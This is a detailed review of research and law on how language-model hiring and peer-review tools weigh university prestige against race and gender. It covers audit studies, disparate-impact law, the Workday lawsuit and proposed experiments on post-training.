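The interaction shows whether prestige matters more for one type of college. In an invented example, the selective and less selective HBCUs score 8.2 and 7.4, and the matched institutions score 8.0 and 7.6. The prestige effect is 0.6 points and the group effect is zero. But the interaction is 0.4, because graduates of the selective HBCU score 0.2 points higher than their counterparts, while graduates of the less selective one score 0.2 lower. An experiment that used only selective colleges, as Karvonen and Marks did, would find the advantage for HBCU graduates but not the penalty at less selective colleges.

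Each cell of the experiment needs several colleges, and researchers would have to match them on region, size, public or private status and the subjects they teach. Single-sex colleges such as Morehouse and Spelman belong in a separate test because they also indicate gender. Researchers would have to leave out the Ivy League, because even the most selective historically Black colleges and universities admit a much larger share of applicants than Harvard does.

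Adding names would help show why a group effect occurs. If all four versions of the résumé carry the same distinctively Black name, the HBCU adds little information about race. If the gap then disappears, it was probably due to inferred race. If it remains, that suggests the model is reacting to something else about the colleges.

No published study seems to have crossed university prestige with race. The closest is *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, which crosses prestige with country and has only one university for each combination. Iso and colleagues tested both HBCUs and lesser-known colleges, so their unpublished coefficients for the lesser-known colleges might allow a rough comparison of the two groups at similar levels of prestige.

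The experiment would need many more résumés than the college test had. If 6 percent of decisions changed between two versions, detecting a 2-point gap with 80 percent power would take about 1,200 pairs. The interaction is the difference between two such gaps, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about twice as many pairs for each gap.

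## When is a preference for certain schools a bias?

Suppose a well-designed experiment found that a model preferred selective colleges and ignored whether a college was historically Black. The model would not be using the college as a stand-in for race, but its preference could still be a bias in either or both of two senses. It might give a famous college's name more weight than it deserves as evidence of a candidate's ability. It might also exclude members of a racial group without a good job-related reason.

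### The case for counting the school

Selective universities choose students partly on grades and test scores, then teach them alongside other strong students. A recruiter who knew nothing else about two applicants could sensibly expect more of the one from the more selective university. A university's name is also quick to read and easy to verify, which helps recruiters who have little time for each application. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, partly because AI tools make it easier to apply.

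Some evidence suggests that the school a person attended predicts their performance. In *Harvard Business Review*, Taras, Shah and colleagues (2020) reported on 28,339 students from 294 universities who worked on business projects in international teams. Students from top universities performed about 19 percent better than students from universities near the middle of the world rankings.

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) found that the academic credentials of applicants to elite US colleges strongly predicted their success after college. To the extent that a college selects on those credentials, an employer can learn something useful from its name.

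Employers also ask for education, though job advertisements usually specify the level and subject of a degree and rarely the institution.

### The case against

A résumé tells a recruiter much more than the name of a university, so the relevant question is how much the name adds:

justified school bonus = expected performance with school A and the rest of the résumé − expected performance with school B and the same rest of the résumé

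In an invented example, graduates of a famous university average 5 points higher on a 100-point performance scale than graduates of an ordinary one. Among graduates with the same skills, grades and experience, the difference is only 1 point. A model that already gives credit for skills, grades and experience should add 1 point for the famous university, because adding 5 would count the same strengths twice.

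The difference in performance between graduates of higher- and lower-ranked universities may often be small. Taras and colleagues found that performance improved by only 1.9 percent for every 1,000 places in the world rankings. At that rate, an employer choosing between graduates of the 50th and 550th universities could expect a difference of about 1 percent. The study measured students on a course, so the figure is only a rough guide to performance at work.

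Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 percent of US families were more than twice as likely to attend one of 12 elite private colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. The advantages that helped rich applicants get in, such as preferences for the children of alumni, did not predict better outcomes after college. A degree from an elite college therefore partly reflects family advantages that don't help an employer. Because income and wealth differ by race in the United States, favoring these degrees can also disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants.

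Language models may be especially bad at judging how much a school's name should count, since their preferences seem to follow fame more than academic quality. None of the tests of how models treat schools compared the advantage given to a university's graduates with how well those graduates do their jobs, so the tests can't show how much of the advantage is justified.

A large school bonus is harder to justify for experienced candidates, whose work history gives better evidence of what they can do, than for new graduates, whose résumés may contain little besides their education.

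### How human employers treat the same schools

In *Discrimination in the Credential Society*, Gaddis (2015) varied race and college selectivity in a correspondence audit of 1,008 US jobs. The fictitious candidates had degrees from Harvard, Stanford or Duke, or from less selective public universities in the same states.

| Candidate | Employer response rate |
|---|---|
| White name, elite university | Nearly 18% |
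| Black name, elite university | 13% |
| White name, less selective university | Just over 11% |
| Black name, less selective university | Under 7% |

An elite degree raised the response rate by roughly 6 percentage points for both Black and White candidates, but did not close the racial gap. Black candidates from elite universities did only about as well as White candidates from less selective ones. When employers responded to Black candidates, the jobs also tended to have lower salaries and less prestige.

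A model that favours elite universities therefore behaves much like human recruiters. That doesn't justify the preference, because the same recruiters also favoured White names by about 5 points. The audit also didn't measure whether the candidates employers contacted would have been better at the job.

Employers may rely on the school less when they have another sign of quality. In *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016) sent employers fictitious résumés with degrees from different kinds of college. For business jobs, candidates with a bachelor's degree from an online for-profit college were 22 percent less likely to get a callback than those with one from a non-selective public college. In health care, for-profit credentials also reduced callbacks, except in jobs that required an outside check on quality, such as an occupational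 licence. This pattern would fit employers using the school mainly to fill gaps in what they know about candidates.

### Splitting an effect into three parts

Audits that change only the name leave out real differences between groups in education and experience. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to include those differences and then separate acceptable reasons for a gap from unacceptable ones.

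The researchers generated 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44. They took realistic combinations of race, gender, age, state and education level from a US census survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, and drew names from government records. Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with the job.

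The total effect of gender is the difference between the average score if every candidate were a man and the average if every candidate were a woman, allowing for age and race. It has three parts:

total effect = direct effect + qualification effect + proxy effect

The direct effect is the change in score when the candidate's gender changes but their qualifications, name and address stay as they would have been. In symbols, it is

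E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Here Y is the score, x₀ and x₁ are the two groups, and W(x₀) is the qualifications, names and addresses that candidates would have if they belonged to the first group.

The qualification effect is the part of the gap that comes from differences in education level and years of experience, and the proxy effect is the part that comes from names and addresses. Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so the size of each effect can depend on which one changes first. Yu and colleagues calculate the effects in both orders and average the results.

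For GPT-4o-mini and software developers, the total gender effect was −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so comparing average scores would have found no gap. But that total combines three effects that nearly cancel. The qualification effect favoured men by 1.63 points, while the direct effect favoured women by 0.88 and the proxy effect favoured women by 0.78.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 cases, covering gender and race, the five occupations, several models, and résumés presented as text or as images with and without a photo. Some cases appear in more than one of these counts:

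- Direct and indirect effects cancelled out in 6 of the 120 cases.
- Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53.
- Only qualifications mattered in 6, and only proxies in another 6.
- A direct effect appeared in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé had no photo and did not state the candidate's race or gender.

There is reason to doubt the last result. Without a photo, a model can learn about gender only from the text, which depends on the candidate's name, state, education, experience and age. The method treats the first four as qualifications or proxies and accounts for age separately, so the direct effect of gender should be close to zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred gender from details such as names and then used it, but by the researchers' own definition, an effect that comes from a name is a proxy effect.

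The way the researchers grouped the data is a more likely explanation. To get stable estimates, they sorted first names into a few broad categories and reduced seven education levels to three. This put master's degrees and doctorates in the same group, so if more men than women had doctorates, a preference for doctorates could look like a direct preference for men.

Names also predict gender so well that the method may not reliably separate the effect of being a man from the effect of having a man's name. For accountants, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite showed a direct effect of 5.3 points in favour of men and a proxy effect of 6.2 points in favour of women, although the total effect was 1.1 points. The researchers have not yet tested whether their method can recover a bias they deliberately put into a model. Until they do, there is more reason to trust the total effects than the split between direct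 and proxy effects.

### Where the school's name belongs

*PopResume* counts education level as a qualification but does not model the school's name. Its résumés list fictional schools chosen to suit the degree and occupation, so the names don't indicate real prestige or the candidate's race. An auditor who added real schools would have to decide whether the name was a qualification or a proxy.

In an invented example, positive numbers favour Black candidates and negative numbers favour White ones. The direct effect is +0.3 points and the indirect effect is −0.3, so the total is zero. Degree level accounts for −0.1 of the indirect effect, and the school's name accounts for the other −0.2.

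| Part of the effect | School's name counted as a qualification | School's name counted as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Qualifications | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Proxies | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

If the school's name is a qualification, the auditor would object only to the direct preference for Black candidates. If it is a proxy for race, the auditor would also object to a 0.2-point penalty against them, even though the model's scores are the same.

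The choice also affects the remedy. Suppose the developer removes the direct effect, and Black candidates now score 0.3 points lower on average. The auditor will either accept the whole gap as a difference in qualifications or attribute two thirds of it to an unfair proxy.

Data on job performance could settle some of this. If the school's name justified only 0.05 points of the 0.2-point gap, given the rest of the résumé, those 0.05 points would count as a difference in qualifications and the other 0.15 would be unjustified. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are one choice among several and that the right choice may vary between jobs and countries.

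### Diplomas, business necessity and the four-fifths rule

US law has dealt with a similar problem since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In that case, a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma for jobs outside its labour department, the lowest-paid department, where it had previously confined Black workers. It later added aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Employees without diplomas who had joined the other departments before the rule were still doing their jobs well.

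The Supreme Court ruled that the company could not use requirements that excluded Black workers and had no demonstrated link to job performance, even if it did not intend to discriminate. This is the basis of disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally useful, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

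*Griggs* concerned the level of education, but the same reasoning should apply to a bonus for elite universities. An employer would need evidence that graduates of those universities do the job better, and a claimant could propose a skills test instead. If an employer deliberately used colleges to screen out Black applicants, that would be intentional discrimination, and business necessity would not be a defence.

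Enforcement agencies have traditionally used the four-fifths rule to look for disparate impact. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem if the difference is also statistically significant. Suppose a tool without a school bonus advances 48 percent of White applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.88. If adding the bonus changes the rates to 50 and 36 percent, the ratio falls to 0.72. That could prompt an investigation, but it would not by itself make the bonus unlawful.

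### How pooled audits hide gaps

The result of a four-fifths test depends on which applications the auditor combines. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Software from one company, pymetrics, assessed all the applications between 2018 and 2022. It judged applicants by comparing how they played a set of online games with how at least 50 people already in the role played them. It did not use language models or read résumés.

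Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But when the researchers tested each position separately, about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6 percent) failed for Black applicants. These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions failed, and those positions received 14.7 percent of all applications from Asian candidates.

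If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the failing positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The 26 percent is a share of Black applicants' applications, although Stanford HAI describes it as a share of the applicants themselves. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7 percent, applied to at least one failing position.

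Stanford HAI illustrates the difference between pooled and separate results with a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of White applicants for the warehouse job, and the reverse for the finance job. Both groups then have a pooled recommendation rate of 50 percent, even though the tool recommends Black applicants for the finance job at only 0.67 times the rate of White applicants.

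In the actual data, positions with small gaps probably pulled the average above the threshold more often than large opposite gaps cancelled each other out. Only 0.5 percent of positions failed for White applicants, so large gaps against them were rare. Averaging could hide failures even among similar jobs. Computer and mathematical jobs had a combined ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, just above the threshold, but about one in six of those positions failed.

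An audit that pools different jobs could hide a preference for elite schools in the same way. The preference might matter a great deal for an investment bank's graduate programme and hardly at all for warehouse work, and the audit would combine the two.

Shared software also makes a school preference more harmful. Among people who applied to ten positions, the pymetrics software recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which the employers did not all depend on one vendor. An applicant whom one recruiter rejects for attending an obscure college may find that the next recruiter cares less, but this is less likely if both employers use the same model with the same preference.

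### What New York City's audits cover

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that play a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach.

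These audits don't test how changing details on a résumé affects the outcome, so they can't measure the effect of an applicant's school. If a preference for elite universities lowered the selection rate of Black applicants, an audit might show the gap but not its cause. It would not detect a preference that disadvantaged poorer applicants of every race.

Bommasani and colleagues write that the city also appears to tell auditors in its guidance to merge data from different positions and even different employers. They cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

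### Federal, state and EU rules

A 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to rely less on disparate impact. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The agency argued that these cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race.

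The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, may soon withdraw its guidelines on disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. These are apparently the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would remove a familiar benchmark but would not change Title VII, so applicants could still sue employers themselves.

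California and Illinois have moved the other way. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, make clear that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. The law also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups, but it has no similar rule about colleges.

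The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. Separate EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. An employer whose school preference put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage would have to show that the preference was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

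### The Workday case and the plaintiff's degree

The main US test of these rules for AI screening is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, in which he alleges that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

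In 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its tools, even though it does not decide whom they hire. The company later argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to the case. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" and suggested it would expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and other countries.

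The claims against Workday that survived a June 2026 ruling include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

Mobley's complaint mentions his degree from Morehouse College, but the lawsuit alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, not by college. The degree could still matter as evidence, since marking down Morehouse graduates would in practice penalise Black men.

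Mobley may not have to prove that this happened. Title VII normally requires claimants to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, but they can challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis. If a court treated an AI screening model as that kind of process, applicants might not need to know as much about how it treated their schools.

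## Why might name effects fall while school effects remain?

Researchers have several explanations, and more than one could be right. Developers may have trained models to disregard race and gender but not prestige. Their training text may link elite universities with success. Models may also consider education because employers ask them to, or the way researchers measured the two effects may explain part of the contrast. School effects also became less common in most of the models that Iso and colleagues compared, so these explanations don't have to account for a constant school effect.

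### Post-training as the cause

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models learned a preference for White names from their training text and that later post-training reversed it. Basu and Chakraborty credit training on human feedback for the small effect of names in their test, and think credentials received less attention. Howell and colleagues write that alignment training "has not targeted" institutional status. All three teams tested finished models, so none observed what the training changed.

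*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compared ten post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families with their base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Each model made 70,800 choices between pairs of invented candidates across 177 US occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status instead of hinting at them with names.

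A regression estimated how much each detail changed the log odds of selection. If two candidates differ only in a detail with coefficient β, the chance of choosing the one who has it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table gives the coefficients before and after post-training, and the chances they imply.

| Detail | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Chance before (%) | Chance after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
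| Woman rather than man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 50.6 | 53.2 |
| Black rather than White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
| Disabled rather than not | −0.035 | −0.087 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 52.3 | 59.9 |

Post-training made the preferences for women and Black candidates about five times as strong, and the weight on education about 4.5 times as strong. This contradicts the simplest version of the explanation, in which post-training removes race and gender effects and leaves the effect of education unchanged. But the base models chose almost at random, so they had little preference to remove. Much of each increase may come from the models learning to do the task.

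Dividing each coefficient by the one for education expresses each effect in years of education. Being a woman was worth about 1.2 years before post-training and 1.3 after, and being Black was worth 0.9 before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9, even though Wang and colleagues describe post-training as making it worse. By this measure, post-training hardly changed how much race and gender mattered relative to education.

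The study varied years of education, not the university, so it can't show what post-training does to a preference for Harvard. Models may also react differently to a stated race than to a name. The base models' slight preference for Black candidates doesn't fit the idea that training text teaches a preference for White ones, but all the models are from 2024 or later, and older base models may have had different preferences.

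Wang and colleagues also examined post-training data for Olmo 3, the only family in their study with fully public training data. About 110,000 of its 2.15 million examples concerned safety. Of those, 5.8 percent mentioned gender and 5.1 percent mentioned race. The researchers did not count examples about universities or prestige, which would be an easy way to check whether Olmo's developers addressed prestige bias.

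### What developers test for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Anthropic organised its June card, for earlier models, around the same three.

The question-answering benchmark describes people in an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Its categories include race, gender, age, disability, religion and socioeconomic status, but not university prestige. OpenAI has also tested whether its chatbots treat users differently based on gender and race.

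These choices fit the idea that developers pay more attention to race and gender than to schools. But they are weak evidence about training, because a company can train for things it doesn't report testing, and Anthropic's list doesn't show what Google or OpenAI leave out.

### Elite universities in the training text

Models could also have learned to associate certain universities with success. In *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent 432 product managers, engineers and executives at Google, Meta and Microsoft. They reported that Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared 72.45 percent of the time, compared with 8.56 percent in LinkedIn data for the same companies and jobs.

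The first figure is the number of times the four universities were mentioned divided by the number of invented people, not the share of those people who attended one. One person can have several degrees, so the figure can exceed 100 percent. It was 116.67 percent for GPT-3.5, 72.92 percent for Claude and 27.78 percent for Gemini.

The comparison also mixes different levels of seniority. A third of the invented people were vice presidents, a much larger share than in a real company, and senior staff more often attended these universities. Giving the three career levels equal weight raises the LinkedIn figure to about 15.5 percent. The models still mentioned the four universities nearly five times as often as that, even though one prompt was meant to steer them towards other colleges.

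All three models are now old, but Howell and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer one. They had GPT-4.1-nano write 8,000 academic CVs for invented people at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities. The model gave those at the famous universities more publications and citations, and listed them as tenured far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the model had learned something closer to a stereotype than to the facts.

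The same CVs make it harder to attribute the contrast between names and schools to training text. The model gave tenure to 54.6 percent of the men it invented and 31.1 percent of the women, a gap of 23.5 points, compared with 12.9 points nationally (53.7 and 40.8 percent). Invented academics from racial minorities also had less tenure and weaker publication records on most measures. If associations in the text were enough to affect judgments, gender and race should have mattered in peer review too, but their average effects there were much smaller than the effect of prestige.

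Something may therefore stop a model from using what it has learned about gender and race. Post-training is the obvious explanation, but the evidence is indirect because a different model, GPT-4o-mini, reviewed the papers.

### Using information the employer asked for

A model that gives weight to a university may be following its instructions, since Iso and colleagues asked about educational background but not names in their prompt. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so it could reduce the influence of names while preserving that of schools, even without a specific effort to combat racism or sexism.

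If models use the school as evidence of ability, the school should matter less when they have better evidence. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* provides some support for this. In its journal experiment, MIT's lead over Guayaquil shrank from 0.53 points with a little-known journal to 0.15 with *Nature*. Part of that drop may have occurred because scores near the top of the scale had little room to rise. A famous journal is also a mark of prestige, so the result doesn't show that models judge the quality of the work rather than its reputation.

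Models also seem willing to cite a university as a reason for their judgments. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) quotes AI-written peer reviews in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite called lower-ranked affiliations a possible concern and QwQ-32B praised higher-ranked ones. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in models' explanations, even when those attributes had clearly affected the decisions. Models may treat a school as a legitimate consideration and a name as one they shouldn't mention.

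This explanation works better for hiring than for peer review. A reviewer can judge the whole paper, and Howell and colleagues argue that an affiliation adds nothing when the text is identical. Instructions to consider education also can't justify a higher salary offer for a graduate of the fictional Hogwarts.

### Unequal measurements

Some of the contrast comes from differences in how the studies measured name and school effects. The mislabelled names in Iso and colleagues' study weakened only the name effects, and Basu and Chakraborty's swaps included credentials other than schools.

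*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* offers a fairer comparison because it tested name and school changes with the same four models and on the same scale. The gap between MIT and Guayaquil exceeded the largest gap between names by about 0.20 points, roughly 2.4 times the standard error of that difference if the two estimates are independent. All four models had a significant school gap, but none had a significant name gap. Differences in measurement therefore probably don't fully explain why school effects are larger than name effects.

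But the result depends on which schools the researchers chose. MIT beat the University of Chile by only 0.189 points. That is about 0.10 more than the largest name gap, a difference of 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. An experiment that compares the most famous university in a field with an unranked one will tend to find that schools matter more than names. The study also didn't test an earlier generation of models, so it can't show that name effects fell while school effects remained.

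Final scores may also hide small name effects. A model that outputs a score of 7 also assigns probabilities to 6, 8 and every other possible score. Howell and colleagues report that *Justice in Judgment* found biases in those probabilities that were barely visible in the final ratings. A name could slightly raise the probability of a 6 while the model still outputs a 7, whereas a stronger school effect could change the score.

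### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Older research suggests another reason to distrust small name effects. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked them to describe the writer. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models were fairly positive about African Americans when the prompt stated race, but negative when only the writer's dialect suggested it. The gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

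The bias also depends on the task. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used tweets with the same meaning in two dialects and found more bias when models compared the tweets than when they rated each one separately.

Bai and colleagues, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), adapted the Implicit Association Test. In one version, a model has to attach either "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a mixed list about careers and family. The score is

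bias = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means it always did the opposite. Models that showed little bias on direct questions had significant biases on 15 of 21 stereotypes.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated those 15 tests on newer models, with and without reasoning before the answer.

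| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The biases clearly remained in these models, but reasoning reduced the average bias by more than two thirds for OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Reasoning most reduced associations between race and guilt, and hardly reduced those involving skin tone or weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning did not reduce those associations in the same way.

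Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly, the model agreed with negative stereotypes about Black people 49.6 percent of the time before post-training and 8.1 percent after. In word associations, where 50 percent would be neutral, its rate of linking "black" with guilt, weapons and other negative ideas rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. But when names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" replaced "black" and "white", the post-trained model's rate was 38.5 percent.

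Sun and colleagues found signs that post-training had made a smaller Llama 3 model represent "black" as a colour when the context was unclear. Some of the 91.4 percent may therefore reflect associations with the colour rather than with Black people. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "black" and "white" with one that was clearly about race, the share of biased associations fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

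These results suggest that post-training reduces bias most when a model can detect that race or gender is involved. A distinctive name makes that easy. A preference for Harvard may not resemble any bias the model was trained to avoid, so post-training would not reduce it. If this is right, subtle racial clues should hurt candidates more than names do, but the résumé tests give little support for that. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured members of HBCU alumni networks, and faint ethnic clues barely affected the scores in Chen and Xiao's study.

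### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could give the same résumés to one model before and after post-training, and measure how much a different name, a more prestigious school and an extra year of relevant experience each change the log odds of an interview. Because post-training makes models more responsive to almost everything, the researcher should divide the name and school effects by the experience effect before comparing the two versions of the model.

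| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Post-training targets race and gender | N/E moves towards zero after post-training, but S/E changes little |
| Training text favours elite schools | S/E is already well above zero in the base model |
| The model follows the employer's instructions | S/E falls sharply when the prompt says to disregard the institution |
| The contrast comes from measurement | N/E and S/E are similar in size on the same résumés and scale |

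The first two results could occur together, because a model might learn both preferences from text and lose only one in post-training. The experiment would need many names and several pairs of schools, some close in prestige and some far apart.

Base models often don't answer questions properly. Showing the model a few completed examples would help, and so would recording the probability of "yes" instead of a single answer. If E were still close to zero, the ratios would be too unstable to use.

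Olmo 3 would be a good model to test first, since researchers could trace any change back to its public training data. Repeating the test on Llama 2 and a newer Llama model would show whether post-training itself changed between generations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their flagship models, so only those companies could run the experiment on them.
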